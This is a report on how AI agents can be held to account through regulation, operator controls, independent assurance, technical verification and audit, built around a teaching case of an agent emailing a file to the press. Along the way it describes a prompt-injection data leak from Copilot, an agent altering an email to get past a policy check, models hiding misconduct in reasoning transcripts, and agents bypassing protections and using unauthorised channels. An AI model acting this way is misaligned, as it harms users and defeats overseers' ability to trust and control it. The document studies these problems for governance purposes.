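# Where accountability for AI agents should sit: regulation, independent assurance, technical verification and audit

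## AI agents, their operators and the four ways of holding them to account

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision. Most of today's agents combine a language model with software that lets the model use tools such as a browser, an email account, a customer database or a payment service. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes such loops running from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several sub-agents working at once. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with an email account can send a bad email itself.

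Firms and individuals now give AI agents everyday tasks, and some of these go wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer became unusable. It also describes a security test in which researchers emailed malicious instructions to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user and got sensitive information out of the agent without the user's knowledge. In this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads while doing a task.

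Accountability for AI agents concerns who must answer for an agent's actions, to whom, and on what evidence. Four functions could provide all or part of the answer. Public authorities can set and enforce rules, with the operator's own management controls working under them. An outside body can examine the operator and publish an opinion. Software can check signed records. Investigators can reconstruct events after damage occurs. A country or a firm may use all four, but money and engineering effort are limited, and people disagree about which function should carry the most weight. All four depend on records, which the operator usually writes and keeps.

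### The parties

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and normally holds its logs, which are automatic records of events such as tool calls, approvals and messages. The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model or the agent software, which may come from different companies. An affected third party is anyone affected by the agent's actions who did not choose the agent, such as a patient whose file went to the wrong address. In the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is usually the operator and the "provider" is often the developer.

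One organisation can fill several of these roles. A firm that runs an agent for its own paperwork is both principal and operator. A shopper who lets a company's agent buy groceries is only a principal, and may never see the agent's logs.

People disagreed about how to divide responsibility among these parties before agents became common. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, summarises arguments from public comments. Some commenters favoured holding the developer to account, because it makes the early decisions and knows more than anyone downstream can. Others favoured the deployer, because many risks appear only in use and the setting determines the actual harm. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on operators. NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers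 should be accountable and should pass information to each other. It was writing about AI systems in general. The operator's share of responsibility is probably larger with agents, since the operator usually chooses which folders the agent can open, which tools it can call and which actions need a person's consent.

The chain can also have more than two links. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged capability, often from a third party, that an agent can load), a tool and finally an outside service, possibly with a human approval somewhere in between. In one of the paper's examples, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a skill that calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log includes the second agent's call but not the fact that another agent set the task or that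 the skill was chosen during the run, so anyone reading the log sees only the immediate executor.

### One email and four inquiries

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose document agent may read one matter folder (the papers on one piece of business), summarise it and email documents. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Its internal policy is more exact, requiring a grant for any email with an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the particular file and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. An authorization server issues and logs these grants. The agent's settings are looser than the policy and let it email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer.

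On 6 March 2026 the agent emails a file to a press address outside the firm. The agent's chat window has logged a confirmation under an employee's account. The mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through, logs the delivery. The authorization server's log contains no grant that covers the email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have, a detail taken from an earlier version of the story by Nian and colleagues. The firm is both principal and operator. The developer is whoever supplied the model and the agent software, and the affected third parties include everyone whose information was in the file.

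A regulator would first ask whether any law covers this agent and whether the firm complied, for instance by keeping logs, which the EU AI Act will require of high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. The regulator may find the firm at fault over missing logs without learning why the agent wrote to the press. Governance also covers the firm's own controls, including which manager let the agent write to any address and who has the authority to switch it off.

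Independent assurance is an outside body's opinion, judged against stated criteria, that third parties can rely on. The practitioner would care less about this press email than about whether, as the firm states, a person approves every external email over a fixed period and under a written policy. The email is one of many, and a sample might miss it. The opinion goes to customers, insurers and business partners who are deciding whether to trust the firm with their papers.

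Technical verification is a mechanical check, from signed or attested records, that a specific statement about an agent is true. Here the statement would be that a valid grant, issued before the email was sent, names this recipient and this attachment. A program checks the grant's signature and compares the addresses and the file hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file does. If the firm runs the check at the gateway before delivery, an email that fails it does not leave the firm. The program cannot establish what the employee thought the confirmation was for.

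Post-hoc audit reconstructs what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Here it would try to establish whether the press address came from the employee or from a sentence hidden in one of the folder's documents. Nian and colleagues add that the agent may first have tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, changed the content and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt, which a bare list of actions would not show. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent was carrying out an ordinary errand or evading the rules.

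| Function | Question about the email | Who does it | When | On finding a fault | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: public regulation and the operator's own controls | Did the firm meet its duties for this agent? | A public authority; beneath it, the firm's management | Rules before use, enforcement during or after | The authority can order changes, fine the firm or restrict use, where a statute allows; management can cut the agent's access | Configuration, written policies, any logs the law requires |
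| Independent assurance | Is the firm's statement about approvals true against set criteria? | An outside practitioner, usually one the firm hires | At intervals, for a stated period | Qualify or withhold the opinion, or resign | The firm's statement, the criteria, logs and grants |
| Technical verification | Does a valid grant cover this recipient and this file? | Software that the operator, a counterparty or another key-holder runs | Before the action, or at any later time | Block the action if the check comes first; otherwise report a failure | Signed grants, keys, the agent log, file hashes |
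| Post-hoc audit | What happened, did it break a rule, and who is responsible? | Internal or outside investigators, sometimes for a regulator or court | After a complaint or an incident | Attribute responsibility, recommend repairs, supply evidence for a claim or penalty | All of these, with the gateway log, the reasoning transcript and system documentation |

The powers in the fifth column differ more than the questions do. A public authority or a court can punish the firm against its will, which no practitioner or program can do. A technical check can stop the email if the firm put the check in its path beforehand. The practitioner's strongest sanction is to refuse to give the opinion that the firm is paying for, which hurts the firm only as much as its customers care about the opinion. An audit after the event can't undo the email, but it produces an account that a court, an insurer or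 a board can act on.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that someone examining the system can tell whether it kept to its policy and, if it did not, who or what was to blame. Auditability is a property of a system that leaves enough reliable evidence for an auditor to reach those findings. Auditing is the work of reaching them. A firm can hire excellent auditors who learn nothing because its agent left no usable evidence, or run a highly auditable agent that nobody audits.

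They write the result of a defensible audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under examination is s, here the sending of this file to this address. The context, c, includes the confirmation in the chat window and any earlier attempt that a policy check blocked. The finding, ν, is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The responsible component, or chain of components, is r, which might run from the employee through the agent to an email tool that another company wrote. The guarantee that protects the record is σ, which matters here because somebody at the firm could have edited the log after the complaint arrived. A verdict missing any of the five is incomplete or untrustworthy. A third outcome, besides compliance and violation, is that the auditor cannot decide. This happens when the record lacks a field the policy depends on, such as the approval, however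 many other events the log contains.

Many firms already trace their agents' steps on dashboards, a practice engineers call observability. Nian and colleagues consider this insufficient for an audit. A dashboard can show an operator that something happened, but it does not record approvals or the caller's identity, and its records are not protected against editing.

They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definitions, under which an auditor has to reach the verdict from the record alone. It is less clear for legal accountability. A court may order a firm to compensate a client whose file its agent sent to the press, even if the court never learns which component failed, much as an employer may owe damages for an employee whose motives stay obscure. Records still matter for a good deal, including whether the firm can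 pass the cost to the agent's developer and whether anyone can repair the fault. Zhao is more cautious and treats compliance with a stated policy, legal compliance and liability as separate judgments.

### What counts as assurance

In accountancy, assurance has a fixed meaning. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. An assurance engagement under this standard involves a responsible party, who answers for the subject being examined (here, the firm with the agent), a practitioner, who examines it, and intended users, who read the report. The practitioner measures the subject against criteria, or benchmarks, using evidence that must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Before accepting an engagement, as Zhao explains, the practitioner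 asks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it has no criteria. The claim "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant that a person had approved" can pass if the firm provides the logs.

The standard allows two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Omissions count as misstatements, so a firm that leaves an unapproved email out of its March figures has misstated them. If the evidence supports neither level and a qualified conclusion would not serve the users, the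 practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or, where the law permits, withdraw. The standard's definition of assurance excludes consulting and agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out a settled list of tests and reports the findings. Much of what vendors sell as AI checking probably belongs in one of these two categories.

Outside accountancy the vocabulary is much looser. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines one as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The audits examine the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.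 The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law requires nobody to hire one of these organisations. In this law, "verification" means independent assurance by a state-designated auditor, and it involves nothing like a mechanical check of signed records.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and they want outside auditors with deep access to confidential information to do this for the companies that build the most capable models. They define an "audit" as a systematic, evidence-based examination meant to provide assurance. Both this outside verification and their audit belong under independent assurance, as do most things called AI audits. They exclude companies that only deploy models built by others, such as the firm with the document agent. The kind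 of audit they propose would cover the firm's supplier but not the firm's own decision to let the agent email any address.

### The records and who writes them

Five kinds of record bear on the email. What each is worth depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

- The configuration sets out the agent's tools, its limits, its approval steps and the standing instructions to the model. The operator writes most of it on top of the developer's defaults. Because it exists before the agent runs, it can establish that the agent was able to email the press and cannot establish that it did.
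- The agent log lists the steps of a run. The agent, or the software around the model, writes it, and the operator holds it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, defined such activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and already had in mind their use for tracing an incident back to particular users' choices. For the press email the entry gives the recipient, the file's hash and the confirmation in the chat window.
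- The reasoning transcript, or chain of thought, is the text in which the model works out what to do. The model produces it, and the operator or the developer may keep it. Intentions often surface there before any action reflects them, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Ezell and colleagues point to a weakness: in one experiment, strong training pressure on the transcript, such as penalties for reasoning about cheating, led models to hide the misconduct.
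- The authorization log lists each grant, who approved it and when. The authorization server writes it, and in Zhao's firm the identity team exports it.
- The gateway log lists deliveries, with a hash of every attachment that the gateway computes for itself. The mail gateway writes it, and the IT department exports it.

Ezell and colleagues would add documentation of the system and its tools, because without it an investigator may know what the agent did but be unable to explain it.

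The authorization log and the gateway log are independent records, meaning that the agent does not write them. An auditor needs them because signatures on the agent's own log help show that nobody has altered its entries (integrity), but not that it contains every relevant event (completeness). Signatures cannot reveal an email that the agent never logged, but a gateway log can if every email passes through the gateway.

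Independence from the agent is a weaker condition than independence from the firm. Zhao's gateway and authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, although other teams run them, and nobody outside the firm holds a reference copy to check the agent log against. Zhao's reasoning assumes that those teams record accurately and that the agent's team cannot alter their logs. That is a fair assumption for an internal auditor investigating one department of a large company, but it is less useful to the person who complained, whose dispute is with the whole firm. The complainant does have the email, in a mailbox that the firm does not control. The email is good evidence that the file arrived, but it does not show whether anybody approved sending it, so the complainant has to ask the firm.

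## The case for regulators, and for operators governing themselves

When the complainant in Zhao's example asks whether anybody approved the email, the firm can refuse to answer. It may also have no record to show, because nobody required it to keep one. Advocates of regulation start from this problem. A law can specify in advance who must answer for an agent, require that party to keep records it would rather not pay for, and punish it if it does not. Their opponents reply that only the firm knows what its agent can access, and that the firm already answers for its employees. In their view, a firm has done most of what a regulator could sensibly ask if it lists its agents, gives each one an owner, limits what each may do and requires a person to approve risky actions.

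### Why a law might have to come first

After an incident, the firm using the agent can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the firm's settings, and both can blame the employee who clicked on a confirmation. Contracts settle part of this among companies, and a large customer can insist that a supplier keep its agent's logs. But a patient whose file went to the wrong address has probably signed no contract about the agent with any of them, so only a law can establish who is accountable to that patient.

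Regulators have mostly held the organisation that uses the agent responsible. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any AI agents they develop, deploy or integrate. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, confirms in its toolkit for supervisors that firms are responsible for their financial products and services whether or not they use AI, according to a legal bulletin on Mondaq.

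One argument for compulsory records is that nobody can write a reliable log after an incident, so the duty to keep one has to exist beforehand. Another is that logging costs money for storage and engineering time, and the logs may later be used against the firm. Without a requirement, a firm will probably keep the entries that help its engineers repair faults and skip those that would mainly help a claimant.

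This is a good argument for a legal duty to keep records, but lawmakers may not describe the right ones. The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to specify which records to keep.

### The logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties apply in stages. Its heaviest duties and its logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the system must generate the log itself, so manual notes by staff do not satisfy the rule. The duty runs from deployment until the system's retirement, not just for the current release.

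The log must include events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk (chiefly to health, safety or fundamental rights) or may undergo a substantial modification. It must also support post-market monitoring, in which the provider, usually the developer, tracks how its product performs after sale, and let the deployer, usually the operator, monitor the system in daily use. These purposes serve the companies that make and run the system and the authorities that supervise them. They do not include settling disputes between the deployer and a person whom the system harmed, although the log may help with that.

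Article 12 lists specific log fields for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on camera against a database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This is close to what someone would need to contest a wrongful identification. The Article lists no fields for any other high-risk system, including one that sends messages or makes payments.

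Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. The period must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

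Each duty covers only logs under the party's control. If a vendor hosts the agent and holds its logs, the duty falls on the vendor, and the firm using the agent may have nothing to keep. Together, the two articles probably cover most of an agent's own logs. They cover less of the longer chains that Nian and colleagues describe, in which an agent calls a tool or service belonging to another company, which keeps its own records.

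The wording also matters for disputes. Providers and deployers must keep the logs that the high-risk system itself generates. On a plain reading, this excludes the independent records in Zhao's example, the mail gateway's delivery log and perhaps the authorization server's log of grants, because other software writes them. A firm could keep the agent's log for six months, delete the gateway log after thirty days and still comply with Article 26(6).

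Other parts of Article 26 may matter as much to people affected by an agent's decisions. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. If a system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system. A rejected job applicant who does not know that an agent ranked the applications is unlikely to ask for its log.

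### Which agents count as high-risk

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the Act nor its 2026 reform expressly addresses agentic AI. The Act classifies AI systems, including agents, mostly by what they are for. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to essential services, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Help Net Security gives examples of agents that would fall under Annex III, including those that score credit applications, filter CVs, decide who gets healthcare benefits or sort emergency calls.

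Whether software counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, uses Microsoft's Copilot as its example. A recruiter who asks Copilot to summarise or translate CVs and then judges the candidates personally is not making high-risk use of it. If the recruiting team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, that agent may be a high-risk system. The company may then also become the agent's provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

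Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning, which authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database, but since the 2026 reform it no longer has to publish the reasoning there. Help Net Security doubts that many agents could legitimately qualify, since an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself can hardly be said to have no material influence on the outcome.

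Zhao's document agent is almost certainly not high-risk, and an agent that buys groceries or pays a firm's routine invoices probably isn't either. The Copilot data leak that Ezell and colleagues describe came from an office assistant, and CMS puts everyday use of Copilot outside the high-risk class. The Act requires logs where software helps to decide things about people. That is a sensible priority, but it leaves out much of the harm an agent can do by acting, such as sending the wrong file, deleting records or paying the wrong account.

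### The fines

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, a provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company that turns over €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

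Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a lower cap of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which is €20 million for the €2 billion company. Under this provision, a large company that hands over a doctored log risks a third of what it risks for keeping no log. An authority that detected the doctoring could treat it as a failure to keep the log and apply the higher cap.

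When national authorities set a fine, they must consider, among other things, whether the firm reported the infringement itself, how far it cooperated, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. This gives operators a reason to monitor their own agents closely and report infringements early, as long as they expect the authority to find out anyway. It is also where the case for regulators and the case for operators governing themselves fit together best.

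### The postponement

These duties do not apply to any operator yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

The regulation's preamble explains the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as was the guidance that might have stood in for them, and member states had been slow to set up the enforcement authorities. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would raise companies' costs without justification. The EU had agreed the duty in 2024, and agents spread through ordinary offices while it still lacked the means to enforce that duty. The delay is fair to companies, but it counts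 against the claim that the law can be relied on to put records in place before anyone needs them.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. CMS describes this to its business readers as a strategically valuable opportunity to gain time. The grace period suits products that stay the same for years, but agents rarely do. An operator or vendor may swap the underlying model, add a tool or rewrite the standing instructions within a month. A new model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a new email tool would. The preamble does not define the term, so much depends on how authorities interpret it.

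### Regulators working with the law they have

Data protection law and financial regulation already apply to agents, and some regulators have begun to use these rules. In October 2026 the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also reported that ten large developers of AI models, including Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, had changed their data protection practices or committed to do so after its scrutiny. Those changes concern the models that agents run on, but they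 came from supervision under existing law.

On 8 October the ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) counts 45 questions on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. The ICO attached its current expectations, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out. It expects organisations to choose an agent's degree of autonomy deliberately, to back the choice with permissions, guardrails and approval thresholds that match the risk, and to have a clear way to tell when an agent is operating. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and list of capabilities. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the evidence requests also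 cover six-part agent identifiers and tamper-evident logs.

The ICO's requests on logs go further than Article 12 and apply to any agent that handles personal data, whatever its purpose. If Zhao's firm were in the UK and the file contained personal data, the firm would be within the ICO's reach but outside the AI Act's logging rules. However, a request for evidence is not binding. The ICO intends to use the replies for future guidance and for a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) noted that detailed guidance on particular safeguards was beyond the scope of the ICO's January report. National Law Review raises the harder problem that existing law expects an organisation to explain in advance how it will use people's data, when the organisation may not know what data its agent will collect or where the agent will send it. The British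 government could also loosen the framework. Its *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* asks for views on the tensions between agents and existing data rules, and on whether regulation is a barrier to responsible use of data.

In finance, IOSCO's toolkit gives national supervisors a way of grading AI systems. According to the bulletin on Mondaq, one factor is how far a human controls the outcome, and the toolkit distinguishes four arrangements:

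- Human-in-control: the system only recommends, and a person decides whether to use the recommendation.
- Human-in-the-loop: the system acts only if a person approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts unless a person objects.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without human involvement.

The toolkit also lists recordkeeping among the areas supervisors should look at, and warns that badly configured agents may take undesired steps towards a goal or leak data. These grades are useful only if the supervisor knows which one actually applies. Zhao's firm could cite its statement about approvals to call its agent human-in-the-loop, but the settings allowed the agent to act without approval, so a supervisor who relied on the statement would have graded it too generously.

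US bank regulators' guidance of 17 April 2026 leaves out agentic AI, so a US bank that lets an agent handle payments has to rely on its general duties and its own controls.

### What the legal duty leaves open

An operator could satisfy Article 12 with a log that its own staff can edit, because the Article requires automatic recording but does not prohibit later alteration. A regulator who received such a log six months after an event could not tell from the log alone whether it was the original. A Help Net Security article concludes that a log somebody could silently change is worthless as evidence. That is too strong, since courts and employers weigh editable documents every day, and the article's author has an interest in the claim, as the developer of a tool that signs agents' logs.

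The EU did not use its 2026 reform of the AI Act to close the gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change the reform made, and Article 12 has none. National supervisors can add detail in guidance. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, advises companies to keep records accurate and complete and to protect them from unauthorised changes, but its advice is not binding. For its example of a face-recognition system that checks employees' attendance, the guide suggests that the system's developers could take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the records. That may be practical inside a company, but it makes the people with the most to lose from an embarrassing entry responsible for preserving it.

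The Act also leaves companies to decide which events to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* states that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data a log should contain. In AESIA's method, a company goes through its list of risk-control measures, decides for each whether an event needs a record, and writes the decision down. For a system that helps to choose employees for promotion, the guide suggests logging each action, the user who performed it, the candidates' profiles and scores, and the reasons for each decision. A log like that could settle many disputes. But another company could follow the same method in good faith and leave out the reasons, because no rule requires them. Writing the decision down at least gives an authority something to challenge.

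If the Act had covered Zhao's document agent, the firm might have logged "email sent, user confirmed" and counted that as compliance. That entry would not show whether anyone had issued a grant. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap. AESIA and Help Net Security both point to two draft standards on AI logging, one European and one international, that were unfinished when they wrote.

It is also unclear who will read all these records. The preamble to the 2026 regulation acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their authorities, and urges the Commission to give its AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff. Under the reform, with some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. Most firms that only use such a system stay under their national authority. An incident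 with a high-risk agent from one of the large AI companies could therefore involve two authorities, one for the vendor and one for the firm that ran the agent.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to take up a case, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. If an authority sends its request ten weeks after the event, the reply may come after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. By then the companies may have deleted the logs, unless someone has told them to preserve them.

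The number of agents will add to regulators' workload. The ICO's January report describes four futures that combine high or low capability with high or low adoption. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) notes that the ICO thinks the two with high adoption are likely to matter most to organisations. In one of them, agents are only "just good enough to be everywhere". No authority could examine more than a small fraction of those agents, so most firms would in practice be supervising themselves.

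### The operators' case

The argument for self-governance starts from how companies already supervise employees. A firm gives an employee a job description, access to some systems, a spending limit and a manager. If the employee oversteps, the firm disciplines the employee and often pays for the damage. No public authority approves each hire or reads each employee's email, and most firms manage tolerably well.

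Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at the US firm Debevoise & Plimpton, apply this model to agents. They accept that a company's legal obligations stay the same when it delegates work to AI. They want companies to adapt the controls they already have for staff, starting with the difference between access and authority. An employee may have a key to a room without the authority to enter it. Zhao's agent had access to every address in the world but authority to write only to one lawyer, with a grant. A written rule might be enough to keep a trustworthy employee within their authority. For agents, the lawyers recommend backing written instructions with technical limits, such as restricted access, approval gates, monitoring and logs.

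They would also test agents with significant authority from time to time, under realistic and hostile conditions, to see whether the agents respect restrictions, protect sensitive information, wait for approval and resist attempts to talk them into taking more power. When an agent oversteps, the company can narrow its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it or retire it. The lawyers concede that no set of controls can rule out misconduct, but they argue that good controls reduce the risk and help the company show that it behaved responsibly.

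A company has the advantage of knowing its own business. Nothing in the AI Act is as exact as the rule on grants in Zhao's firm, and a general law could hardly include such a rule, because it suits a firm with confidential papers but would be absurd for one that sends out brochures. The company can also act faster. A manager can restrict an agent's permitted addresses in an afternoon, whereas the AI Act's duties will reach the first high-risk systems more than three years after the Act came into force. And a company's own controls can cover every agent it runs, including those outside Annex III.

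The regulators' own advice supports much of this. The ICO expects each agent to have an owner, a purpose, a set of permissions and an approval threshold, and the Debevoise lawyers either recommend these or give advice that implies them. The two camps largely agree on what a well-run firm does, but differ on whether anyone outside the firm needs to be able to see that it does so. The US bank regulators left agents out of their guidance, so for now the matter is largely up to the banks. However, the Debevoise lawyers report that federal banking agencies and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions and poor supervision.

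### Controls that only the firm can see

The comparison with employees is weakest after something has gone wrong. An employee who sent a confidential file to the press can testify about what the manager said, may have kept a copy of the instructions, and has their own reasons to contradict the company's account. An agent lacks this independence because the operator usually holds the records of its instructions and reasoning, and controls the system that would generate any later explanation. Replacing a clerk with an agent can produce far more detailed records, but it also removes a person who could have disputed them.

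Approval gates have a similar weakness. According to the Mondaq bulletin, IOSCO's toolkit warns that human overseers tend to rely too much on AI output and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. Article 14 of the AI Act calls this over-reliance automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it and to stop the system. An employee who has approved two hundred harmless emails will probably approve the next one without opening the attachment, but the log will still show a human approval and the firm can truthfully report that it has a gate.

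Many firms also lack evidence that their controls exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes companies that point to an organisational chart when asked about oversight. The article rejects this as a control and calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also finds that most mid-sized companies have a log retention policy, but that many cannot prove it covers the AI systems in question or that anybody knows how to retrieve the entries.

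These are failures of execution, and a defender of self-governance can answer that companies should govern themselves properly. A company that keeps a real inventory of its agents and tests them will catch most of these failures. Some companies will do this because errors lose them clients, and those with more agents and more to lose have a stronger reason to do it.

That answer does not help outsiders tell a careful firm from a careless one. Zhao's firm would have looked careful because it had a strict policy and a statement about approvals. A client deciding whether to send the firm its papers could have read the statement and perhaps the policy, but not the agent's looser settings. Before the incident, only the firm could have compared the policy with the settings, and a manager who noticed the mismatch in February would not have had to tell the clients.

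## The case for independent assurance

Clients of Zhao's firm cannot check its agent's settings against its written policy, but an outsider given access by the firm could do so and report the result. Company accounts already work this way. Investors rely on the signed opinion of an accountant who has read the company's ledgers. Supporters of independent assurance for AI argue that it would let clients, insurers and the public tell careful firms from careless ones without a regulator having to inspect every firm.

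### Why private auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument for independent assurance in their January 2026 paper on the companies that build the most capable models. They first argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some of the important facts are legitimately secret. A developer that described its safeguards in full would help people get round them. What companies do publish rarely gives exact test conditions or reveals whether somebody softened a bad result, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Ordinary operators have a similar problem. Zhao's firm, for example, cannot publish the records that would show whether a person approved each email, because they also show who its clients are and which papers it holds about them.

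Somebody therefore has to check these systems on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues do not want to leave this to the company, because its managers are under pressure to release products and may push a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify its own work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, made the same point when the governor signed her bill on AI auditors, saying that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

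Proponents of independent assurance also do not want to rely mainly on the state. Governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models, and they adapt slowly when the models change. Private auditing also avoids concentrating oversight of AI in one institution. The state would supervise the auditors by setting minimum requirements for their competence and independence, accrediting them and punishing negligent work. Financial auditing works in roughly this way.

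The argument is weakest on the state's capacity. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found problems which the developers then fixed. Private auditors would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and the paper lists increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality among its most urgent challenges. Several of its 48 authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies took the paper's advice. The paper's points about secrecy and self-interest hold up despite these ties.

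The case for independent assurance is also commercial. Without an outside check, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the precautions. An audit gives buyers a reason to prefer the careful company and gives insurers a basis for setting prices. One audit can also serve many customers. A hospital and a bank deciding whether to send papers to Zhao's firm could read the same report instead of each inspecting the firm.

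### What the auditor sees and what the auditor trusts

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors get more time and access and test more of the company's statements.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, tested from outside in several versions and with its safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states about its own practices, including that it is hiding nothing | Possible now |
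| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid 2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The inner workings of every model, continuous monitoring, major decisions as the company makes them, and anything else the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with large investments soon |
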